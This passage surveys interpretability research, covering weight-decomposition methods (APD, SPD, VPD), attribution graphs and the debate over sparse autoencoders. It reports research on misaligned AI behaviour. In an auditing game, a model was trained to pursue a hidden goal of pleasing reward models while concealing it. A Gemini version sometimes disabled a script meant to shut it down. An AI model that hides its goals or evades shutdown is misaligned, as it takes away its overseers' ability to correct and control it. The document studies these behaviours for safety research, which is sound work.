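Apollo Research expected the attributions to cause further trouble in transformers, because a gradient can be a very poor estimate of the effect of removing a component. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens whose scores are equal except that one component adds 10 to the first token's score. The first token then gets 99.995% of the attention. Removing the component would lower this to 50%, but the gradient predicts a drop of less than 0.05 percentage points. The gradient is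 this small because the component has already pushed the attention close to 100%, so the component could look unimportant despite its large effect. Apollo Research planned to replace the gradients with a learned estimate of how much of each component is needed for a given input, and later versions of the method did so.

APD's sensitivity to settings is a more serious problem outside toy models. Braun and colleagues often had to try many settings before APD found the correct solution, which they could recognise because they knew roughly what the components should be. Nobody knows that for a language model, so researchers could not check their settings this way.

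## From toy networks to a language model in weight decomposition

Five months after APD, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, a method that is more stable and needs less compute. The three had moved from Apollo Research to Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research, and by May 2026 they and five colleagues had decomposed a small language model.

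### Removing parts at random

SPD splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts, which Bushnaq and colleagues call subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Here v is the direction a subcomponent reads from and u the direction it writes to. Unlike SVD, SPD can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. It also needs far less memory than APD. A 768 by 3,072 matrix contains about 2.4 million numbers, but each subcomponent takes only 3,840 to store. However, a mechanism that has a rank above one or spans several layers is split into several subcomponents, which researchers then have to group.

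SPD also stops using gradients to estimate which parts matter. A small network for each subcomponent predicts its causal importance, g, on the current input. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay fully in place. An importance of 0 means that removing it, completely or partly, should make no difference. Training tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask:

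m = g + (1 − g) r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1, so the mask lies somewhere between g and 1. Suppose three subcomponents contribute 3, 0.5 and 0 to one of the network's outputs, which is therefore 3.5:

| Subcomponent | Contribution | Importance g | Random r | Mask m | Masked contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

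The masked output is 3.4, close to the original. If C contributed 1, the full output would be 4.5 and the masked output only 3.6. That gap would tend to increase C's importance during training.

One loss penalises differences between the masked network's outputs and the original network's. This loss alone would be lowest if every importance were 1, because the masks would then remove nothing, so a second loss adds up the importances (raised to a power p) and pushes them towards 0. As in APD, another loss trains the parts to add up to the original weights. Researchers no longer have to fix the number of active parts in advance, the setting that had caused the most trouble in APD.

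Masks also help with the attention head whose gradient was misleading. A mask of 0.2 would reduce the component's contribution from 10 to 2 and the attention from almost 100% to 88%, so its effect would show up in the loss.

### Results on toy networks

SPD did better than APD on the toy models of superposition. Its subcomponents pointed in the right directions, and their lengths were within about 1% of the correct values, so the shrinkage seen with APD was almost gone.

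Bushnaq and colleagues then tested the prediction that weight decomposition would avoid feature splitting by inserting a matrix that leaves a two-dimensional activation unchanged. Of the 20 subcomponents available for the matrix, SPD used only two, the fewest that can add up to it. APD failed on this network.

APD and SPD gave different results for the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both found one part per function in the matrix leading into the neurons. APD also divided the matrix leading out of them by function, but SPD found 50 subcomponents there that were always active together, which suggests a single large mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen setting. This is plausible, since SPD also splits that matrix into about 100 parts when the penalty on importance is too strong, which also makes the outputs less accurate. But this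 explanation implies that the researchers had not known the right answer for one of their own test networks. SPD's results can also depend on its settings, although they found it much less sensitive than APD.

SPD also worked when the team spread the neurons over two or three layers, though the results varied with the random starting point.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) still used gradients in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, but decomposed them instead of the weights. They looked for directions in weight space such that a few of them can reconstruct the gradient of the difference between a model's outputs on two inputs. The method recovered the intended mechanisms of several toy models almost perfectly, but its results on a real transformer and an image model were preliminary.

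### First attempts on transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) adapted SPD to text. SPD had predicted a subcomponent's importance from a single number, its response to the current token. Christensen and Smith noted that in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first for what comes next, although the word is the same. They therefore let the network that predicts importance take other tokens into account.

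The first test used a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Its input was a string of random tokens in which one special token appeared twice, the second time at the end, and the model had to repeat the token that had followed its first appearance. To do this, the model must record, at the position after the first special token, which token came before. At the last position, it must then use that record to find the token to copy. SPD found one subcomponent in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token. That matrix probably needs more because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The decomposition matched the model's outputs closely, but it reproduced the attention in the first layer less well than in the second.

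Next they decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Of the 96 active subcomponents, two in the first layer's MLP responded only to parts of Bryant's name and one only to "Woods". Removing their directions from the original weights made the model much less likely to name the right sport. It could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse.

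With two sentences, however, training can easily build a new shortcut to the right word instead of finding the mechanism GPT-2 uses. Christensen and Smith made this harder by replacing only a random selection of layers at a time, so a shortcut could not rely on the rest of the decomposition. Their evidence that they had avoided shortcuts still came mainly from ablations.

### Searching for the worst ablation

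When Goodfire's researchers applied SPD to language models, they found failures that random ablations had missed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which searches for the most damaging ablations.

Suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0 on some text. Half of them add 1 to an output and half subtract 1, so removing all of them changes nothing. Random masks typically shift the output by about 3, but removing only the 50 negative ones shifts it by 50. Random masks almost never come near this combination, so the average loss can stay low even though removing some of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents can do a lot of damage.

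That would be a problem for anyone using the decomposition. A researcher who edits a model removes specific parts, not random ones. Combining explanations of different texts also means switching on parts that were unimportant for some of those texts.

VPD keeps the same masking rule but adds a loss for which it chooses r by gradient ascent. It moves each r, within the range 0 to 1, in the direction that makes the outputs worse, while training the subcomponents and importances to reduce the resulting error.

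Such a search would make even a good decomposition look broken if it could pick a new combination for every text. In a network with superposition, circuits that are not in use still add a little interference, which normally cancels much as in the example above, but the search would keep only the interference that pushed one way. The team therefore made the search use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, because a combination that does damage across many texts is more likely to reveal a real flaw.

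VPD also has a new penalty that discourages a subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. Suppose one subcomponent is fully important on 500 of 1,000 tokens, 250 for each job. SPD's penalty is the same whether the subcomponent stays whole or splits in two. The new penalty multiplies the number of tokens n by log₂(1 + n), which gives about 4,480 for the single subcomponent and 3,990 for the two separate ones combined, so training slightly favors the split.

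### A language model in 10,000 parts

The team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a public collection of text and code. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, and left out the matrices that translate between tokens and activations. VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available and used 9,972. On average, 205 of these (about 2%) were important at each token.

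Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the decomposed model predicted text under different masks. They also worked out how far into training the original model was when it predicted text equally well.

| Subcomponents in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
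| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents worked less well than using random masks, probably because VPD trains on random and adversarial masks but never directly on this case. The team considers these figures better than the 10% that OpenAI reported for its largest SAE on GPT-4, since the SAE replaced activations at only one layer and VPD replaced nearly the whole model. But a small four-layer model and GPT-4 improve very differently during training, so the percentages are weak evidence about which method is better.

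The decomposition did much worse under adversarial ablation. The team measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two models make identical predictions. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the divergence was 0.83, and the masked model could still write text that made some sense. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, when the predictions were unrelated to the original model's. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. The team thinks a better search during training would help, but it doesn't know how resistant to adversarial ablation a decomposition must be before researchers can safely combine explanations.

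### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD's treatment of the MLPs with ordinary transcoders and with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several layers. They replaced all four MLPs at once. For the same number of active parts, VPD increased the prediction loss less than the transcoders did, under three ways of counting parts.

This comparison favoured VPD because it trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally learn to match each layer's activations. When the team trained the methods on the same objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it held up better than the transcoders on an objective it had not trained on. So the evidence that VPD is more efficient is fairly weak.

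To compare how easy the parts were to interpret, the team gave a language model several passages that activated a part and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as latents from normally trained transcoders, and better than those from transcoders trained on the final predictions. These results held only when the team ignored importances below 0.1, which it considers fair because such small importances contribute very little to the model's performance.

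The result on feature splitting is stronger. The team ran VPD with half, twice and four times as many available subcomponents as in the main experiment. The number of subcomponents used, the number active per token and the quality of the predictions all stayed about the same. By contrast, transcoders with 32,000 latents used many more of them than transcoders with 4,000, and a separate check of the latents' directions indicated that the larger transcoders were splitting existing features instead of finding new ones.

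VPD avoids splitting largely because it tests ablations in every combination. If it split one mechanism into 100 narrow copies and marked only one as important on each text, a random mask would partly switch on the other 99, and their combined contributions would spoil the output. A transcoder has no such check, because latents that do not fire contribute nothing.

### Attention spread over several heads

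An attention head uses one matrix to compute a query from the current token and another to compute a key from every earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its token gets. Two other matrices determine what information the head copies. Researchers have usually treated each head as a unit, as in the circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, but several heads can jointly perform one function.

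VPD decomposes each of these matrices for all the heads in a layer together, so one subcomponent can belong to several heads. If x is the current token's activation and y an earlier token's, a head's attention score is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

score = Σᵢⱼ (vᵢ · x) (uᵢ · u′ⱼ) (v′ⱼ · y)

The vectors v and u belong to the query subcomponents, and v′ and u′ to the key subcomponents. The middle factor differs between heads because it uses only the entries of u and u′ that belong to that head. The formula leaves out a rotation that makes this factor depend on the distance between the tokens. If a query subcomponent responds with 2, a key subcomponent responds with 3, and the middle factor is 0.5 in one head and 0.25 in another, the pair adds 3 to the first head's score and 1.5 to the second's.

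The team studied the second layer, where six heads share 15 query and 48 key subcomponents. One pair of query and key subcomponents was active on almost every token and made several heads attend to recent tokens, especially the previous one. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while removing any of the others hardly affected it. This is better evidence that the heads jointly perform this function than the spread of the subcomponents' weights across several heads, because weights can be present without having any effect.

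The same query subcomponent also interacts with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, a few tokens back in some heads and much further back in another. The model could use this information to close brackets or continue a list.

A third behaviour involved phrases such as "it is" and "there are". One query subcomponent responded to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it was usually important only after "it", "there" or "here", which activated the matching key subcomponents. This mechanism worked mainly through one attention head and partly through another. It was crude, and often linked a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

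### How the model predicts "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced circuits through the whole model. In one case study, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". The team kept the subcomponents fixed and looked for the smallest set that could make this prediction, testing the set against adversarial masks. They found a set of 150 subcomponents and used gradients to estimate how strongly each one influenced the others.

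Two routes contributed most to the answer. On the first, subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the next word, "lost". When the team removed the last subcomponent on this route from the original model, the top prediction changed to "his". At least one subcomponent on this route is polysemantic, responding to both women's names and scientific text. On the second route, MLP subcomponents respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

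The team then repeated the search without adversarial masks and got a much neater circuit of only six subcomponents, almost exactly on the same two routes. With everything else removed, these six give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model, and they also work when "lady" replaces "princess". But when the team searched for the most damaging way to restore the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six can't suppress other parts of the model that favour different words.

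Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have this problem, because most methods for finding circuits do not test the worst case. The missing backups and incomplete tests in the GPT-2 circuit support this suspicion. Still, failing an adversarial test doesn't prove that a circuit is wrong, since the search can also exploit harmless interference. The larger circuit was not fully robust either. Its probability for "her" was almost 1 with only the 150 subcomponents in place, but adversarial masks lowered it to 0.443.

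A second prompt, "The prince lost", produced a circuit of 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess circuit. The prince circuit lacked the route that carries femaleness. When the team ran the princess sentence with only the six most useful subcomponents from the prince circuit, the model predicted "his". The model may therefore treat "his" as the default and need specific evidence to choose "her".

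Even the larger circuit shows only which subcomponents influence each other on one sentence, and nobody can calculate the model's output from it. Its links come from gradients, so they can still understate the effect of some parts.

### Editing the weights by hand

If a subcomponent is a separate mechanism, changing it should change one behaviour and leave others alone. The team tested this on a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP that was active on the "eyes" of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They kept its reading direction v and replaced its writing direction u with a multiple of the direction for the token "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, without further training.

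The team compared the edit with LoRA fine-tuning. LoRA trained on ten examples did less damage to the text around the emoticons but more damage elsewhere. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both measures. The team had picked emoticons because several subcomponents seemed to handle only emoticons, so the test favoured the edit. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* acknowledges the remaining gap but notes that this was the first editing method the team tried. An edit like this may be most useful when there are few labelled examples, or when people need to know what they have changed.

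### Decomposing only part of a model

Goodfire's researchers were optimistic about larger models, and the forum post announcing VPD called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Two months later, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) described scaling it up as costly and risky, and said that the most advanced models would require several orders of magnitude more scaling. They proposed decomposing only the mechanisms a model uses on a chosen set of texts, and leaving everything else in one large leftover matrix for each weight matrix.

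On the chosen texts, training searches for harmful ways to remove the leftover matrices, so the subcomponents have to produce the right answers without them. On ordinary text, the leftover matrices stay fully in place. Training still needs ordinary text because, without it, the subcomponents produced the right answers on the chosen texts, but removing them caused widespread damage elsewhere.

Vigouroux and Sharkey used the same four-layer model and focused on CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. They found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. A model made of only these subcomponents behaved fairly similarly to the original on CSS but broke down on other languages. In English, it tended to repeat "the".

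They also tried a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small, which was too big to decompose in full without more engineering. They chose two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to these lines stopped the model from predicting the abbreviations and barely changed its predictions on other text. Swapping the writing directions within two pairs of subcomponents made the model write "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas. The swap is more impressive, because training had not optimised for it and these were the only two pairs they tried. But short memorised phrases are easy to edit, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect knowledge about the world to be harder.

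Their paper also gives some reason for caution about the full decomposition. When researchers ran VPD twice on the four-layer model from different random starting points, the directions of the best-matching subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a mechanism of higher rank can be split in many ways into rank-one parts that add up to the same thing. Some may come from incomplete training, or from parts that keep working because they drift away from the original mechanism together. Targeted decompositions of the two Python lines agreed much better, but they were also much simpler, with one containing 77 subcomponents compared with the 1,708 that the same lines used in the full decomposition. The number is smaller partly because parts that always work together on such a narrow set of texts can merge.

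Decomposition can also miss backup mechanisms, because the penalty on importance favours keeping only one mechanism when either of two is enough to produce an answer. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network that learned the same copying task twice, and their method missed many of the duplicate parts. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. Anyone trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model could delete one copy and leave another behind. Full decompositions have not solved this problem either. The follow-up extends VPD but is not an independent test of it, because Sharkey also managed the work on VPD.

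A reader of the forum post raised a more basic objection. VPD separates mechanisms by finding tokens on which each one is not needed, but the circuits that matter most for safety, such as those behind sustained deception, might be active on a large share of tokens. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find parts that are almost always active, as it did for attention to recent tokens, but conceded that it would have trouble separating several circuits that are all in use on every token. In theory it should be able to separate very common circuits that are not always active at the same time, but the researcher did not know whether it could in practice.

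## Whether the concentration slowed interpretability research

Weight decomposition grew partly out of frustration with SAEs, so work on SAEs contributed even to rival methods. This makes it harder to estimate how much the concentration on SAEs slowed interpretability research. People have argued about this since early 2025, and some of the harshest judgements come from researchers who had worked on SAEs.

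### Google DeepMind's second thoughts

When Smith and colleagues published their disappointing results with SAE probes in March 2025, they speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. The probing experiment alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had reported failures in steering and in unlearning (making a model lose particular knowledge), and most of the few successes involved simple concepts in somewhat contrived settings. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. The large investment had made most sense as a bet that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability, which now looked unlikely. They turned to model diffing, models trained to deceive, and reasoning models, though they did not call SAEs useless.

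In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team was more critical of itself, admitting in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* to "significant tactical errors" in 2024. The team had judged its SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active latents. A perfect score would have been meaningful, but nobody knew how useful a slightly better one was. An SAE that explains 82% of the variance instead of 80% may still miss whatever a researcher is looking for. The team felt it had learned little in the six months after "Towards Monosemanticity" about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. Nanda said much the same about the first half of 2024 in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month.

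The Google DeepMind team learned more once it used proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models to learn something about a longer-term goal. These showed that SAEs are good at finding things nobody was looking for. Two researchers supervised by the team were using SAEs to study why models make things up when they came across latents that seemed to track whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or claim not to know the answer to an easy question. But the team thinks researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a labelled dataset.

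This admission deserves weight because the team had reason to defend its earlier work. But it is mainly about how the team measured progress. Better tests in early 2024 might have sent people to other methods sooner or led to better SAEs. The team was also recruiting for its new approach, so it had some reason to draw a sharp contrast with the old one.

### Potts's case for a portfolio

Potts argues that converging on SAEs was unreasonable even given what people knew in 2024. A strong enough theory can justify backing a method before there is much evidence for it, but he considers the theory behind SAEs shaky. Sparsity conflicts with accurate reconstruction, and even a perfect reconstruction at a fixed level of sparsity would not identify one correct set of latents. For example, the original sparsity penalty is the same for one latent that contributes 2 as for two latents that contribute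 1 each in the same direction. Given this uncertainty, he thinks the field should have spread its effort across more methods.

Suppose, as a toy example, that SAEs have a 50% chance of being a workable method, a rival has a 30% chance, and each group has a 30% chance of making a workable method useful. If ten groups all choose SAEs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%. If five of them choose the rival instead, it rises to 56%. Sharing tools such as Gemma Scope would help the SAE groups, but couldn't raise their chance of success above 50%, because the method may not work. If the rival has only a 10% chance of being workable, though, an even split lowers the figure to 46%. The case for spreading out therefore depends on how promising the alternatives looked. By mid-2024 probes and steering vectors had already worked for some purposes, which favours Potts.

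Potts also objects that negative results from outsiders made little difference until influential supporters of SAEs became critical, at which point many people abruptly abandoned the method. He compares this to learning that a jigsaw is good only for cutting curves and concluding that carpentry is useless. In his view, regular benchmarks would have given outsiders' ideas a fairer hearing. His group built AxBench in a few months with little money, and he thinks Anthropic could easily produce such tests all the time. He admits to some sour grapes about the attention that Anthropic's ideas receive.

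Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued that a field still working out its goals needs freedom from fixed metrics. Potts shares their worry that benchmarks can encourage small improvements to old ideas. Google DeepMind's experience supports both sides, since it had a metric in 2024 and spent months improving a score from which it learned little.

### An objection to working from the bottom up

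While Potts wanted a wider range of interpretability research, Dan Hendrycks, who helped develop representation engineering, and a co-author wanted less mechanistic research of any kind. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. They recommend that AI researchers start from large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do when they predict the weather without following every molecule.

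The essay also argues that an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind without leaving out unusual cases, which is often where the danger lies. It calls the returns from a decade of interpretability research "roughly nonexistent". One of its examples is a 2023 study at DeepMind, in which researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, that handled a single task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

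The compression argument is a serious objection to seeking a complete explanation of a large model, but it is much weaker against a partial explanation that answers one question. Representation engineering also leaves out unusual cases, since a single direction can hardly include them all. The evidence doesn't clearly favour working from the top down either. On AxBench, the reading direction from "Representation Engineering" steered slightly worse than an SAE latent, although difference of means, another top-down method, beat both.

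In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts disputes the claim about returns. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of inspecting image classifiers to find a better classifier. Later, the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns, helped researchers improve some alternatives to the transformer. These are real returns, but neither came from SAEs, and they improved models' performance without obviously making them safer.

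### What attribution graphs found

The strongest reply to the critics comes from discoveries that researchers made with SAEs and their relatives. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model produces a particular word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If fₖ contains the values of the latents at layer k, the transcoder's version of the MLP output at layer l is

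ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗ fₖ, summing over every layer k up to l

The matrix Dₖₗ holds the directions that latents at layer k write to layer l. For each prompt, the team added the reconstruction errors back in and fixed the attention weights at their original values. The latents then affect one another in a simple way:

influence of latent s on latent t = fₛ × wₛₜ

The weight wₛₜ measures how strongly s feeds into t. The value of t before its threshold applies is the sum of the influences on it, including those from the errors and the words of the prompt. For example, if a "Texas" latent has a value of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "say Austin" latent, it contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. If a "say a capital" latent has a value of 3 and a weight of 1, it also contributes 3, so "say Austin" receives 6 from the two. An attribution graph is a diagram of all such influences. The team then prunes the graph, which typically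 removes about nine-tenths of the latents and other parts and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the behaviour.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. When they suppressed the "Texas" latents and activated "California" ones on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

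In another example, the team asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it had written any of the second line, although the team had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". A probe could have tested for such planning, but only if somebody had thought to look for it.

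The method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published successful cases. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced a smaller model's MLPs with the transcoder without correcting its errors, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. They left out prompts on which the original model was very confident, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher.

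It is also unclear how much of this required a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the same procedure still gives useful insights with plain MLP neurons, though they found transcoders worth the considerable resources needed to train them. Arora and colleagues later used neurons to find the same groups for the Dallas question, but that doesn't show that neurons would have revealed the planned rhyme.

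### A model with a hidden goal

SAEs also helped in an auditing game that Sam Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which teams used different techniques to try to discover a model's hidden goal. The researchers first trained the model on fictional documents about the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to act on biases it had never been rewarded for, such as adding a verse about the task to the end of a poem, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models.

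Google DeepMind counts finding this hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. But it warns that a small share of the documents in the auditors' dataset were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate search by meaning. It is highly uncertain whether the same techniques would expose a goal that a model developed by itself.

Lindsey and colleagues later used attribution graphs to study how the goal worked. A latent for the reward-model biases fired on all 100 short prompts formatted as conversations with an assistant, but on only one of the same prompts without that formatting. When they suppressed this and related latents, the probability of starting the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. The general goal explained other behaviour less well. When the model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, most of the influence came from other latents, apparently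 because the model had also learned a simple habit of mentioning chocolate during training.

This describes a hidden goal in more detail than a probe could. However, the team already knew the goal and had trained its transcoder on the fictional documents. The latent's constant activity also resembles the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in other test models, so a goal that arose naturally might be harder to find.

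### Judging methods by tasks

Some researchers think the reaction against SAEs has gone too far. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls it an overcorrection, although its author says SAEs did not help at all with his own research. The post argues that many latents are interpretable and that the reconstruction error can show when the latents miss something important in a circuit. It also suggests improvements, such as using earlier tokens to decide which latents should be active.

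The post discusses one of the more worrying findings about SAEs, which Heap and colleagues reported in 2025. When a language model described the latents, SAEs trained on random networks seemed about as interpretable as those trained on real ones. The post mainly attributes this result to the automatic descriptions. That is plausible, since people who read the latents themselves had found a clear difference in "Towards Monosemanticity", but it means a good automatic score is weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything about the model.

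A broader objection is that judging research by task performance can discard understanding. A method may reveal something true about a model and still lose to a well-written prompt. If only the score counts, researchers who study a model's internals must do extra work that competing methods avoid, and research that improves understanding but not the score will end. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post added that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories.

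Google DeepMind replies that a task can test understanding. Its researchers studied a version of Gemini that sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. If so, a clearer prompt would solve the problem. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important ideas, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. But they expect too many researchers to choose it because it is enjoyable.

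In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who worked on both GPT-4's SAE and OpenAI's sparse models, defends the older ambition of understanding mechanisms. He thinks this understanding makes it much easier to tell what is really going on, and points to progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. He also wants measurable progress and, according to Barez and colleagues, proposes starting with loose tests of whether a circuit explains a behaviour and making them stricter as methods improve. The two sides therefore agree that researchers need tests, but disagree about whether a better explanation is enough or must also help with a practical problem.

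### Which results could have come sooner

The concentration can only have delayed results that researchers could have produced earlier. The table gives an assessment of whether they could have done so for the main results from 2025 and 2026.

| Result | What it needed | Possible in 2023 or 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple methods beat SAEs on known concepts | Old methods and an SAE to compare them with | Yes |
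| Attention probes | A simple design and labelled data | Yes |
| Small circuits made of true neurons | The right neurons and better attribution | Mostly |
| Reading a narrow fine-tuning subject from averaged activations | Simple arithmetic and suitable test models | Partly |
| Steering against awareness of being tested | A 2023 method and a model that often recognises tests | No |
| Rebuilding the gains from reasoning training | Reasoning models to study | Hardly |
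| Weight decomposition | A new method and lessons from SAEs | Probably not much sooner |
| Attribution graphs | Transcoders, at least for the published version | Not without work related to SAEs |

The clearest delay was in comparing SAEs with simple methods (first row). Linear probes and difference of means were already available when the first language-model SAEs appeared in 2023. Outsiders had to wait until later in 2024 for a large public collection of SAEs such as Gemma Scope, but the laboratories could have tested their own much earlier. AxBench made the comparison in January 2025, so the avoidable delay was probably about a year for the laboratories and a few months for everyone else.

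The most important step for neurons needed no new technology, because the 2024 comparison of circuits could have included true MLP neurons. RelP came later, but it uses rules from 2015. The result might have been less striking on the models of the time, because newer MLP designs may favour sparse activations.

More steering research in 2024 could not have produced the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because no suitable model existed. Nanda says the work would have been impossible even a year earlier. A wider range of research might still have produced better tools for it. Google DeepMind reports that the method that worked best used a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. The team is sure that better methods exist but does not know what they are.

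Weight decomposition and OpenAI's sparse models were both partly responses to problems with SAEs. If fewer people had worked on SAEs, researchers might have taken longer to find these problems, but finding them probably did not require so much of the field. ARC claims that researchers have underinvested in tiny networks. Anyone could have trained such networks years ago, although ARC's demanding standard for explaining them was new.

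The test also assumes that people who worked on SAEs would otherwise have worked on something else in interpretability. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* attributes much of the boom to Nanda's charisma and to the many young researchers he was mentoring. Some of them might never have entered the field without the boom, in which case SAEs did not take them away from other methods. But Potts says the sudden loss of confidence made many people around him more sceptical of interpretability as a whole.

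### When a simple baseline wins

That scepticism is a problem for people who see the failures of SAEs as evidence in favour of neglected methods. In an exchange with Nanda about the probing results, Sam Marks pointed out that a strong baseline can lower the value of interpretability in general. A steering vector that beats an SAE is still an interpretability method, but if a prompt beats both, there is less need for either. Marks puts linear probes in the same category as prompts when people use the probes only as classifiers, since nobody learns anything about the model from the probe's direction.

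He also doubted that the probing experiment tested the main claim for SAEs, because a classifier that used a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe even if the SAE described the model perfectly. Nanda answered that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap between the two suggests the SAE had not found the right concepts. Nanda had also based his change of mind on many results besides this one.

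If Marks is right, the concentration on SAEs did less harm than a simple ranking of methods suggests. Prompting beat SAEs by a wide margin on AxBench, but it also beat every steering vector. Even if researchers had divided their effort evenly among methods that use a model's internals, prompting would still have beaten those methods on that test.

Marks expects interpretability to be most useful when researchers cannot collect data that separates the behaviour they want from the one they don't. Such tasks are hard to find, as his own example shows. In "Sparse Feature Circuits", his team took a biography classifier that relied on gender and removed the latents for gender, without needing labelled examples that isolated gender. Deleting certain words later turned out to work well too. Marks still thinks the argument is sound, but the test was easier than it had seemed. Steering a model against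 awareness of being tested is a better case, because prompting is poorly suited to suppressing that awareness.

### How the field divides in 2026

The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues describes a field that has split into several research programmes instead of converging on one. It names six, each with its own goal:

- *Pragmatic*: solve safety problems that researchers can test on current models, with whatever method works.
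- *Ambitious*: explain completely how a model computes its answers.
- *Developmental*: describe mathematically how a model's abilities form during training.
- *Across time*: predict unwanted behaviour during training and prevent it.
- *Introspective*: have models report on their own workings, and check the reports.
- *Automated*: let AI systems do the analysis on a large scale.

The division is by goal, so the same tool can serve several programmes. The survey's standard example of automated work is the automatic description of SAE latents. SAEs are not on its list of common pragmatic techniques, which consists of steering vectors, probes, behaviour monitoring, and prompting. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* rejects the choice between pragmatic and ambitious work, arguing that each gets something important right and misses something else.

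The survey's table of contents has headings for SAEs, probing, steering, model diffing and training with sparse weights, but none for weight decomposition. The survey may still discuss weight decomposition, whose goals fit the ambitious programme well.

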